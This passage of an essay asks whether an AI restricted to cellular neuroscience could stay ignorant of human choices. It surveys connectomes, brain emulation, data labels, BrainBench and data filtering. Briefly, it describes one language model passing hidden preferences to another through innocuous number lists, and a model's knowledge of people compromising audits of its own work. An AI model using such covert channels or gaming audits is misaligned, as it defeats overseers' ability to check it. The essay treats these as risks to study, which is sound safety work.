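With the rule switched off, the fly with real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. The rebuild scored lower than the original and involved filling some gaps in the published description, so it may differ in ways that matter. Even so, it's hard to see how the wiring could contain a navigation circuit if scrambling it makes no difference once one number is set.

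Muñoz Arias also tested whole-nervous-system connectomes from one female and one male, without the odour rule. In both, sugar made the proboscis extend, and pushing on a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push. Neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an added controller. An approaching shadow triggered a take-off signal only in the male, though gaps in the female's visual map could have contributed. So far, wiring has predicted reflexes and simple commands much better than the coordinated behaviour that an animal's choices depend on.

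### The mouse

The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the mapped volume. Software traced the cells, and people are still correcting a small fraction of them. The team had earlier recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons in the same region while the mouse watched videos, so they have both the wiring and the activity for many cells.

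The project's best-known predictions come from a model trained on recordings. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on activity from the visual cortex of several mice as they watched film clips, then adapted it to new mice with relatively little extra data. This kind of model, called a digital twin, predicted how a mouse's neurons would respond to images unlike those in its training data, such as moving dots. For the MICrONS mouse it also helped predict anatomical features, including cell type. The model was inferring structure from activity, but a restricted AI would need to infer activity from structure to get from cells to behaviour. The twin also covers only the visual cortex, so it can predict how cells respond to an image but not what the mouse will do.

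Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, extended this approach to regions not recorded in a given mouse. They trained a network partly on data from 20 of the mice in the wheel-turning experiment and used it to infer a missing region's activity from the recorded regions. This works because different mice have similar brains, but it requires recordings of the missing region in other animals.

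Simulations of cortex built from individual neurons and synapses have become very large. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues simulated 31,000 neurons of rat cortex, with about 37 million synapses. They had no connectome for this tissue, so they used an algorithm to place the synapses, largely where the branches of neighbouring cells came close together. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues simulated about 230,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex, adjusting the connection strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

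These models represent a typical piece of cortex rather than a particular animal's brain. A mouse that has learned to expect water on the left presumably differs from an untrained one in the strengths of certain synapses. Models built from average wiring statistics omit these differences, however many neurons they include.

### A chip with no missing data

Neuroscientists often assume that with enough data they would understand the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this assumption by analysing, as if it were a brain, a chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and game consoles, as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

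To mimic studies of brain damage, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors perform simple operations that a particular game happens to need, though a careless researcher could have mistaken one for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Some transistors also seemed "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but this reveals nothing about how the chip works. A method for finding shared patterns in activity detected the clock signal and the signals for reading and writing memory. None of the analyses recovered engineers' description of the chip as a set of units that store numbers, do arithmetic and fetch instructions.

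The transistors in a chip are nearly identical and keep time with a clock, whereas neurons are noisy and varied, and a brain usually copes with losing one. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many of these differences. Their choice of games as behaviours is also questionable, because a good experimenter would start with something simpler. They also mostly applied standard methods once, instead of using each result to plan the next test. These objections weaken the comparison between chip and brain, but they don't explain why the methods gave such misleading answers on a system that should have been easier to understand than a brain.

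Jonas and Kording took for granted a result that matters more for a restricted AI, which is that the processor's behaviour could be predicted without understanding the processor. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and used that to build the simulation, which ran the games. This worked because they knew exactly how a transistor behaves, while worm researchers don't know this about neurons. The enthusiasts also had the games' code, which isn't part of the processor. A brain model with the wrong synapse strengths might be like a working processor with the wrong game loaded.

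### How much of a human brain is missing

The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues published their report, people had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the map of the male fly's nervous system the largest brain map to date. That nervous system has about 167,000 neurons, and a human brain has around half a million times as many.

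Data on activity are even scarcer. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings in the worm cover about half. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Recordings of single neurons in people cover tiny areas and come from patients who already need electrodes or surgery. The electron microscope images lack most of the molecular detail that would help fill this gap, such as which receptors are at each synapse.

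Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for simple neurons. The report estimates that a simplified neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, so a human brain would need roughly 1 to 3 petabytes. About 4,000 to 10,000 of the largest AI chips available in 2025 would together have that much memory, and AI companies run bigger clusters. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues had already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. But they based the connections on MRI scans, which can't show individual synapses, so the model didn't reproduce the brain's detailed wiring.

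The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulating a human brain as "a matter of when, not if", but probably a few decades away. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the report, suggests that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, while emulating mice and humans would require enormous investment.

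### What would make human choices computable

Nobody can currently calculate a human choice from cells and wiring, not even with an AI trained on every existing connectome. The human data don't exist, and results from worms suggest that a wiring diagram alone would not be enough even if one existed.

A reliable way of inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules would change this. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how to do this from worms, flies and fish larvae, in which researchers can measure all three, and then applying the method to larger brains. This project would suit a restricted AI because it involves no human data. A system that succeeded would still have no information about people, but it would have learned the hardest part of turning a map of a human brain into a prediction. The main safeguard would then be that nobody had given it such a map.

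Cost is mostly what limits mapping the wiring of a human brain. Better microscopes and AI tracing have cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on fish larvae. At $100 each, the neurons of a human brain would cost $8 trillion to $10 trillion, and probably more, because human neurons are much larger. Another reduction by the same factor would lower that to roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, which a government or a large company could afford.

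AI could make this happen in less than a few decades. It is quickly getting better at the computational work of tracing cells, correcting errors and fitting models. Slicing and imaging tissue depend on physical machines, so they will probably speed up less. Imaging one human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would also produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although the best compression methods could shrink this by a factor of up to 128.

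Experiments on mice should give some warning before human choices can be worked out from brain tissue. If researchers trained mice to prefer one side or the other, then worked out each animal's preference from its preserved brain alone, they would show that a learned choice can be computed from tissue. The same method might eventually work on people. The first accurate emulation of a human brain would then be a model of the particular person who donated it, including that person's memories and beliefs. Developers of a restricted AI would have to treat a sufficiently detailed map of a human brain as data about a person, even if it contained no record of what that person did.

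## Studies that belong to more than one tier

A map of every synapse in a human brain would be anatomy, but it might one day reveal the donor's preferences. Similarly, many papers in the molecular tier study a single protein and report what an animal did after researchers altered that protein. Neuroscientists and philosophers sort the subject in several ways for their own purposes, but none of these separates the studies that reveal how people choose from those that don't. Anyone choosing training data for a restricted AI therefore can't rely on the name of the field, even though journals already sort papers that way.

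### Sizes, questions, mechanisms and journal sections

Size is the most obvious criterion, but an unreliable one. In 1992 Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski published a diagram that arranges the nervous system by scale. *Levels of Organization*, a similar lecture figure, puts molecules at one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), synapses at a micrometre, networks of neurons at a millimetre, brain systems at 10 centimetres and the central nervous system at a metre. A fruit fly's brain is less than a millimetre across, so this scale would place it among the networks, although it controls an entire animal. Things of very different sizes also interact. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, gives the example of a five-millimetre louse attached to a 13-metre whale. The difference in size is far greater between a molecule of pramipexole and a person whose gambling it can affect.

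David Marr, who studied vision, sorted questions instead of objects. He asked of any system that processes information what problem it solves and why (the computation), what procedure it follows (the algorithm), and what physical parts carry out the procedure (the implementation). *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates these questions with animals that locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how the brain could use this difference. In his model, nerve fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and each cell in a row fires only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the cell whose left-hand fibre adds an extra 0.1 milliseconds responds, and its position gives the direction of the sound.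 Later experiments largely confirmed this model in barn owls, but gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and different circuits.

Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation resembles the one between a shared decision algorithm and tissue knowledge. However, Marr's levels classify explanations, and one dataset can contribute to explanations at all three levels. A recording from an owl is evidence about implementation if a researcher wants to know how long the delays are, and about the algorithm if the researcher wants to know what the delays are for.

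Craver prefers levels of mechanism, in which one thing is at a lower level than another if it is part of it and its activity contributes to what the whole is doing. In his example, the contraction of a pool player's arm muscles contributes to a shot, and the shot contributes to his team's victory. The player's hair contributes to neither, so it has no place in that hierarchy. Levels of mechanism therefore do not rank everything on a single scale. A squid's sodium channel, for example, is not at a lower level than a human choice, because it plays no part in one.

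Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn against confusing levels of mechanism with sizes or disciplines. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022) suggests giving up nearly all talk of levels, while *Defending Levels* (2022) would keep the various meanings and use a few basic questions to tell them apart. Craver's definition is the most precise of these, but it describes how the world is organized, not what a dataset contains. For example, a recording of a channel can include no decisions even though the channel may well contribute to them.

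The *Journal of Neuroscience* has five sections: Cellular/Molecular, Systems/Circuits, Behavioral/Cognitive, Neurobiology of Disease, and Development/Plasticity/Repair. The first three resemble the three tiers, but a paper about a disease could describe a protein, a patient's spending or both. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used abstracts from all five sections to test how well language models could predict findings. Each of the 200 items paired a real abstract with a version that reported a different result, and the task was to pick the real one. The models averaged 81.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 human experts, and did better in every section.

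The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, without the background and methods. Their scores also fell when the researchers swapped in sentences from other papers in the same subfield. General knowledge of the field was therefore a poor substitute for the details of the particular experiment.

### Whether a molecule can explain a memory

The philosopher John Bickle thinks molecular experiments can explain behaviour directly. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) discusses CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on and off. In the 1990s Alcino Silva's laboratory tested mice that lacked the main forms of CREB. The mice could learn a task and remember it for a short time, but they did badly when tested later. Bickle points out that the researchers changed a molecule, measured what the animal did, and described the molecule as a component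 of memory. They usually measured the responses of cells as well, but Bickle regards this as an intermediate step. On this view, circuits are real and help explain other things, but the memory result can be explained without them. Bickle (2022) goes further and proposes an account of the behaving animal that has no levels.

Craver and another philosopher, William Bechtel, dispute this. Bechtel argues that it gives too much credit to whichever part the researchers happened to study, much as geneticists used to announce the gene for a trait and overlook everything else the trait required. The search for genes behind risk-taking went wrong in roughly this way.

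Krakauer and colleagues, who reject Bickle's view, argue that knowing how to change a behaviour is different from understanding it. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, and restoring dopamine partly restores their speed. The causal link is firm, but it doesn't explain why a lack of dopamine makes people slow. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients have less implicit motivation to move fast, as if the effort seemed greater to them. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice. They found cells whose activity tracked the vigour of a movement, and suppressing those cells reduced that vigour. Krakauer and colleagues would usually work in this order, breaking the behaviour into its component processes before looking for the circuits. They complain that papers often use verbs such as "underlies" and "regulates" in place of an explanation, when these verbs only restate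 that one thing affects the other.

Krakauer and colleagues' argument seems stronger. Silva's CREB mice came from Günther Schütz, a molecular biologist who was studying what the protein does in the liver. Nothing about the molecule identifies it as a memory protein, and it took behavioural tests to show that memory depends on it. Both sides agree, however, that the experiment connects a molecular manipulation to a behavioural readout, and that whatever it reveals about behaviour comes through the readout. For someone building a restricted AI, this matters more than the dispute about explanation.

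### Four questions to ask of a study

The first two questions are therefore what the researchers manipulated and what they measured. The manipulation determines which interventions a reader learns about. The measurement determines whether the experiment recorded any behaviour, and a paper's language can be misleading about this. Mirror neurons, for example, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Many researchers concluded that the monkey understands the other's intention. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, these experiments included no separate test of understanding, so they measured only the firing of cells.

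The species also matters, because a mouse's choices can reveal a decision algorithm shared with humans but not the typical human parameters. Finally, the data's labels matter. A label is any other information recorded about the subject, such as a diagnosis, a questionnaire or the name of a drug. Labels can connect cells to behaviour even if the experiment did not measure behaviour. In UK Biobank, for example, the questionnaire connected genomes to behaviour.

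A dataset can include choices in its readout or as labels. Without either, a system learns nothing about choices from even a very large dataset unless the system already has knowledge that connects the data to choices.

| Case | What the researchers vary | Readout | Species | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory gene and fear | CREB in some cells | Freezing, and which cells were active | Mouse | Training history |
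| Neurons playing a game | Electrical feedback | Spikes and game score | Human or mouse cells | Source of the cells |
| Human tissue grafted into rats | Light on the grafted neurons | Licking for water | Human cells in a rat | Donor's diagnosis |
| Tissue from surgery | Current into single cells | Voltage and cell shape | Human | None, or a medical record |
| Receptors and drug reports | Nothing; users choose a drug | Binding strength and written reports | Human | Name of the drug |

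### A mouse that fears a tone

In later experiments, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of the CREB gene to neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region involved in fear. The virus reached about 15 per cent of the neurons there. The researchers then played each mouse a tone paired with a shock, and later tested how much it froze when it heard the tone alone.

Training of this kind normally activates about a quarter of these neurons. If extra CREB made no difference, slightly under 4 per cent of them (0.15 × 0.25) would both carry the added gene and be part of the memory. But when the mice recalled the memory, neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely to be active as neurons the virus had missed. At that rate, the altered 15 per cent would make up 35 to 41 per cent of the active cells. Neurons that received a faulty version of the gene were a twelfth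 as likely to be active. Bickle reports that in a follow-up, researchers killed the neurons with extra CREB after training and the mice permanently lost the fear, whereas killing a similar number at random had no effect.

Most of this is tissue knowledge about mice. It also adds something to a shared algorithm for learning, because it suggests that neurons compete for a place in each memory. It adds very little to what anyone could already predict about people, who also come to fear things that precede pain.

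To remove the behaviour, a developer would have to delete both the freezing scores and the timing of the recall test. The researchers identified the memory's cells with a marker that shows which neurons have recently been very active, and they collected the tissue straight after the test. If the timing were left in, the images of cells would still be labelled with what the mouse was doing.

### Human neurons in a dish

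In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in a dish could learn to play a simple version of the video game *Pong*. They placed about 800,000 cells, grown from human stem cells or taken from mouse embryos, on a chip covered with electrodes. Pulses at different places and rates signalled the ball's position, and the balance of activity between areas of the chip moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable burst of stimulation after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The researchers theorised that neurons change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

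Over a 20-minute session, rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, except in cultures that received no feedback. The improvement was small, and the average rally was still little more than one hit. The paper also described the cultures as sentient, which Fuat Balcı and colleagues criticised in 2023 as unsupported. The paddle's movements wouldn't count as behaviour by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, who reserve that word for responses that matter in an animal's natural life. Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues reported in 2025 that such cultures improved more than standard machine-learning algorithms did when both had the same small number of games. This result is interesting for computing, but it doesn't make the cultures any more like people.

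These experiments provide tissue knowledge and perhaps hint at a shared algorithm for learning. The cells may be human, but the data contain no human-typical parameters, because the only goal was the one the researchers set. Deleting the feedback and the scores would leave an ordinary recording of spikes. If the files include the donor's genome, that would be a better reason for caution than the game.

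Other experiments use brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues converted 240 recordings of eight men speaking Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, sent them to an organoid, and used a conventional algorithm to identify the speaker from its activity. Accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 per cent with two days of training, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. The information about people came from the recordings used in the task. These reveal no choices, but a developer would want to remove them because voices can identify a speaker.

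Omer Revah and colleagues went further in 2022 by transplanting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. They trained the rats to expect water when light activated the human neurons, and after 15 days the rats licked more in response to that light than to light of another colour. The human cells were influencing behaviour, but the rat was the one that wanted water, so the experiment can reveal at most a decision-making algorithm that rats and humans share. The same team also grew organoids from patients with Timothy syndrome, a rare disorder caused by a fault in a calcium channel, and found abnormal neurons. Many people with the syndrome are autistic, so the diagnosis gives some indication of how the donors are likely to behave. Without the diagnosis, the result would only be a difference between two groups of cells.

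### Living tissue from surgery

Surgeons treating epilepsy or a tumour deep in the brain sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach it. If the patient agrees, researchers can keep slices of that cortex alive and record from the neurons. Guilherme Testa-Silva and colleagues reported in 2014 that human synapses weakened by repeated use recovered three to four times as fast as those of rodents. A result like this is human tissue knowledge, which could improve a simulation of cortex but can't be used to predict the decisions of the patient or anyone else.

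In 2018, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues compared surgical patients' neurons with the intelligence test scores in their medical records, and reported that people with higher scores had neurons with longer branches. The correlation was about 0.51 in 25 people. At that strength, knowing the length of a person's branches would remove about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about their score. With so few people, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.75, which corresponds to about 0.015 to 0.6 bits. A test score also isn't a choice, though it helps predict some choices, such as how long people stay in education.

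Other parts of the patient's record may list psychiatric diagnoses, drinking habits and refused treatments, which reveal more about the patient than the neurons do. For example, a note that someone has twice turned down surgery is more useful for predicting their next decision than the shape of their neurons could be. With the full record attached, a few slices of cortex come with an individual model, which may include mental content if the doctors wrote down what the patient feared.

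Deleting the record would remove nearly all of this. But if the researchers also sequenced the genetic material in the cells, the sequences would contain many of the donor's own variants. Someone with the published weights could use those variants to calculate a polygenic score, a possibility that a developer who had deleted the patient's name and notes might overlook.

### Receptors and reports of psychedelic experience

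A table of measurements showing how strongly drugs bind to receptors is ordinary pharmacology, and by itself it is tissue knowledge. In 2022 Galen Ballentine, Samuel Friedman and Danilo Bzdok combined such a table, covering 40 types of receptor, with 6,850 accounts that people had written of their experiences on 27 drugs, mostly hallucinogens. They looked for weighted mixtures of receptors that correlated with weighted mixtures of words, then used measurements of gene activity in human brain tissue to map where those receptors are most common.

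The accounts are rich in mental content, since people described what they saw, feared and believed, and some wrote about whether they would take the drug again. The receptor data contribute much less than the size of the study suggests. Everyone who took the same drug has the same 40 receptor values, so these data can't distinguish between the 250 or so accounts of an average drug. In principle, the drug's name would be just as informative, and with 27 drugs it can provide at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per account. Because there are more receptors than drugs, some mixture of receptors will also fit almost any difference between the drugs, so the way to test the analysis is to predict what people say about a drug left out of it.

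If that worked, the table, unlike a list of names, could help predict what a new compound would feel like before anyone had taken it. A chemist might want that for designing medicines. A few binding measurements and the published weights could then also be used to predict people's states of mind. Removing the writers' names would make it harder to model individuals, but only removing the accounts and the word patterns derived from them would return the table to tissue knowledge.

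### When scale is a good guide

The entanglement of a typical dataset probably does rise from the molecular tier to the cognitive one, mainly for practical reasons, so scale is still a useful first guess. To measure something very small, researchers usually have to take it out of the body or keep the animal still. Recordings of single channels therefore rarely include behaviour, whereas human brain imaging usually involves a task.

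Manipulations don't follow this pattern. As in the CREB and ketamine experiments, researchers can change how one kind of molecule works in an animal that can still act and choose, then measure whatever they like.

Labels can reverse the order of the tiers, because they can accompany data of any size. A few surgical slices with a full medical record could reveal more about human choices than recordings from every neuron in a mouse. Sorting by species instead would cause different mistakes. A rule against all human data would exclude the neurons playing *Pong* and the unlabelled slices of cortex, though neither reveals anything about how people decide, and it would admit a mouse paper whose introduction describes how anxious patients behave.

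## Whether an AI could work in cellular neuroscience without learning about people

A developer who sorts studies by what they measured and how they labelled it could collect a great deal of data about cells that records nobody's choices. It is less clear that an AI trained on this collection would be worth having, or that it would stay ignorant of people. The case for building one rests on four premises:

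1. Cellular neuroscience has valuable tasks that a measurement can score, with no human judge.
2. Developers can keep human choices out of the data for those tasks.
3. A system trained only on that data would be good enough to use.
4. The system would not recover what its developers left out.

STEM AI, the proposal to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, depends on similar premises holding across a much wider range of subjects.

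### Tasks with measurable answers

Much of drug design for ion channels depends on where a molecule sits in a protein. In 2024 Josh Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them, on 428 structures that experimenters had already measured. It placed the attached molecule within two ångströms of its measured position about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a standard program that started from the measured shape of the protein. The error is a distance, so nobody's opinion affects the score. However, a channel works by changing shape, and a single correct structure doesn't show how long the channel stays open.

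Tracing neurons through stacks of microscope images is slow because software breaks cells into fragments or merges neighbouring ones, and people have to correct these errors. PATHFINDER, which Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google described in 2025, tries different ways of joining the fragments and favours those that give a plausible shape for a neuron. In mouse cortex it cut errors in tracing axons, the neurons' output fibres, about tenfold. The team estimated that this could make human correction up to 84 times faster. The reference tracing comes from expert proofreaders, so the method does involve human judgement, but deciding whether two grey outlines belong to the same cell reveals almost nothing about what a person wants.

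Questions about a cell's type can have firmer answers. A probe in the brain picks up spikes without showing what kind of cell fired them. In 2025 Maxime Beau, David Herzfeld and colleagues used light and drugs to establish the types of some neurons in the cerebellum, then trained a network to recognise each type from the shape and timing of its spikes and the layer it was in. The network was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Atlases based on gene activity depend more on judgement, because researchers decide how finely to divide similar cells. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain has 34 classes at its coarsest level and 5,322 clusters at its finest.

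Fitting a channel model means adjusting the conductances in equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's until the simulated voltage matches a recorded one. Jaxley, a tool that Michael Deistler and colleagues published in 2025, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so it can adjust all of them at once. It sometimes fitted recordings orders of magnitude more efficiently than earlier methods, and the team used it to train a network with 100,000 parameters. Because of degeneracy, a close fit doesn't mean the conductances are right. A better test, which also requires no human judge, would be to block one type of channel in the real cell and see whether the model predicts the result.

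### A painkiller and its patients

The painkiller suzetrigine shows how valuable work at this level can be. It blocks NaV1.8, a sodium channel found mainly in pain-sensing nerves outside the brain, at concentrations at least 31,000 times lower than those needed to block other sodium channels. On a simple binding curve, a dose that occupies 90 per cent of the NaV1.8 channels would occupy at most about 0.03 per cent of the others. This selectivity matters because the heart and brain depend on closely related channels. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain. Unlike opioids, it has shown no sign so far of being addictive.

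A machine can measure how strongly a compound blocks a channel, so an AI without any knowledge of people could in principle have helped to find suzetrigine. But the evidence that the drug relieves pain came from asking patients. In two trials, about 2,200 people who had just had a tummy tuck or bunion surgery rated their pain from 0 to 10 over 48 hours. Averaged over that time, suzetrigine reduced pain by about 1.0 point more than placebo after a tummy tuck and 0.6 points more after bunion surgery. It was no better than a standard combination of an opioid and paracetamol.

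Measurements of the channel would not have shown where the drug would fail. In a smaller trial in people with sciatica, pain fell by 2.02 points on suzetrigine and 1.98 on placebo. The drug presumably blocked the same channel in these patients, so an AI scored only on sodium currents would have recommended it as strongly for sciatica as for pain after surgery. Much of the reason for studying such channels also came from research on people, which had found families who felt burning pain, or no pain at all, because of variants in a related channel, NaV1.7.

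This is compatible with the premise, because the AI could propose molecules and leave doctors to run the trials. Drug companies already divide the work roughly this way. But the AI could not learn from the sciatica result unless someone translated it into a new task about cells, such as finding a compound that also blocks a second channel.

### Measurements and papers

A single-channel recording, an image of a synapse and a receptor sequence contain no decisions by an experimental subject, and they are easy cases under the four questions about manipulation, readout, species and labels. But someone chose to make each measurement, and the data can contain traces of that choice.

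In 2025 Andrew Blevins and Ian Quigley found such traces in tables of drug activity. They trained a program on a public database, compiled from published papers, to predict from a molecule's structure alone which of 1,815 authors had published it. The right author was among its top five predictions 60 per cent of the time. A second program, given only these predictions and the identity of the target protein, predicted the molecule's activity about as well as a simple model given the structure. Chemists mostly publish molecules designed for a purpose, so a molecule's likely author is a good clue to its purpose.

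These programs had learned very little about people, since a chemist's favourite structures reveal little about what else the chemist wants. Developers could also avoid most of the problem by testing one large, fixed collection of compounds against every channel, including many compounds that nobody expects to work. Other traces of people are easier to remove. A connectome project logs which proofreader made each change and when, but an AI that traces neurons can learn from the corrected map without the log.

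Papers are a harder problem, because people write them to convince other people. In the introduction to a paper about a potassium channel, scientists explain why anyone should care, often by mentioning patients. In the discussion, they answer the objections they expect from reviewers. A language model that learns to predict this text will learn something about what scientists find convincing, even if the paper is about squid. Accurate knowledge of that kind could compromise an audit of the system's own work.

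Developers could have another AI extract the measurements and discard the prose, although that AI would itself know a lot about people. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that one language model could pass a preference, such as a fondness for owls, to another through seemingly unrelated lists of numbers. This generally worked only if both models started from the same base model, so a restricted AI trained from scratch should be safe from this effect. Copying values out of a table also leaves much less room for hidden signals than inventing lists of numbers.

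Keeping human choices out of the measurements therefore looks feasible, with some care about how researchers selected the data, but removing those choices from the literature would also remove most of what makes it readable.

### How well a narrow system could perform

The best-known evidence that a narrow training set might be enough comes from BrainBench, the 200-item test of altered abstracts. Luo and colleagues found that 15 language models averaged 81.4 per cent on it, compared with 63.4 per cent for human experts. Counting only answers from the most expert fifth of people on each item raised the human score to just 66.2 per cent. The models' answers removed about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about each result, and the experts' about 0.05. The models and the experts also differed in which items they found difficult. The models' difficulty ratings correlated at 0.75 with one another, on average,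 but at only 0.15 with the experts'.

Those models had been trained on a large part of the web. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, tested whether such broad training was necessary. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63 per cent, level with the experts. To reach that score, they had to build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, specifically for neuroscience, because the standard one tended to break up the names of brain regions and transmitters. A version with 774 million parameters scored higher than the experts.

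Later in 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Michael Ramscar and Bradley Love trained models on the same kind of text written backwards, and these also beat the experts. A model can evidently learn which results tend to follow from which methods without reading as people do. But reversed text about patients still contains information about them, so this is no evidence that the models were ignorant of people.

All these models are now far behind the best, but the small one is still a rare example of an AI trained on only one science, neuroscience. Its training papers came from 100 journals and covered all three tiers of the field, including studies of how people make decisions, so its score doesn't show how well a model trained only on papers about cells would do. Such a model has yet to be tested.

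Luo and colleagues proposed changing what the small model reads, for example by adding psychology, to measure how much one field helps to predict another. A similar experiment could test the cells-only model. Researchers would train four models of the same size on the same number of tokens:

| Training text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Papers about cells, with all mention of behaviour removed | The restricted AI itself |
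| Papers about cells, as published | Shows what passing mentions of patients and behaviour teach |
| Papers from all three tiers | Shows how much the restriction harms predictions about cells |
| Chemistry papers | Shows what any scientific writing teaches about people |

Researchers would test each model on a benchmark like BrainBench but made only from abstracts about cells. They would then give each model the same small sample of human choices from Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments used to train Centaur, and measure how well it predicted the rest. Some human data is necessary because a model trained only on text about ion channels could not interpret a gambling task. If the restricted model predicted the remaining choices no better than the chemistry model did, training on text about cells had given it no special advantage in learning to predict people.

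The test about cells would have to be much larger than BrainBench. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that scores 63 per cent from one that scores 58, researchers would need about 1,500 items for each model, or fewer if both answered the same items. This is feasible, since Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 extra items and found them close in quality to those written by humans.

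A shortage of text is a more serious obstacle. A common rule of thumb is that a language model makes the best use of computing power when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, all 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience would suit a model with only 65 million parameters, and the papers about cells would suit a smaller one still. Developers can train larger models by repeating the text, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers would normally discard as poor. A model trained on a narrow corpus would miss that benefit. Measurements are much more plentiful than papers, and images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex take up about 1.4 petabytes.

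### Competition from general models

A restricted AI could be useful and still go unused, because general models have begun to do work that used to require specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes language models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper. On a benchmark scored by computer, 43.7 per cent of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion.

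GPT-6.2, a general model, produced the laboratory result with help from specialised models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and helped choose which designs to test. A similar project at Anthropic also used specialised models to some extent, and found that combining the scores of two structure predictors was the best available way to pick out designs likely to bind. Outside laboratories measured 1,320 designs for 15 targets. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Claude's designs succeeded against 14 of the targets.

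Extra training in biology still helps. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, scored 63.2 per cent on a test of how changes to laboratory protocols affect their outcomes, compared with 55.8 per cent for the general model GPT-5.5. But a specialised model may be built from a general one. GPT-4b micro, the protein model in OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, began as a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and was then trained mostly on protein sequences. Developers who specialise a model this way add knowledge of proteins without deliberately removing its knowledge of people.

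Programs like AlphaFold and PATHFINDER show that a system can be excellent at one cellular task without training on text about human behaviour. General models are useful for the work between such tasks, such as reading the literature, deciding what to test next and writing code to connect the tools. In a restricted project, people would have to do most of this work. They could probably still make worthwhile discoveries, as researchers did before general models existed, but they would be slower than their competitors, and the gap seems likely to grow. The third premise is therefore fairly secure for individual tools but doubtful for anything resembling an artificial scientist.

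### Filtering and relearning

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes the closest experiment to separating the neuroscience of cells from the neuroscience of people. The researchers trained language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters to be capable in biology but not medicine. They used a classifier to mark the medical words in the training text, then either kept those words in the input without training the model to predict them, or hid them completely.

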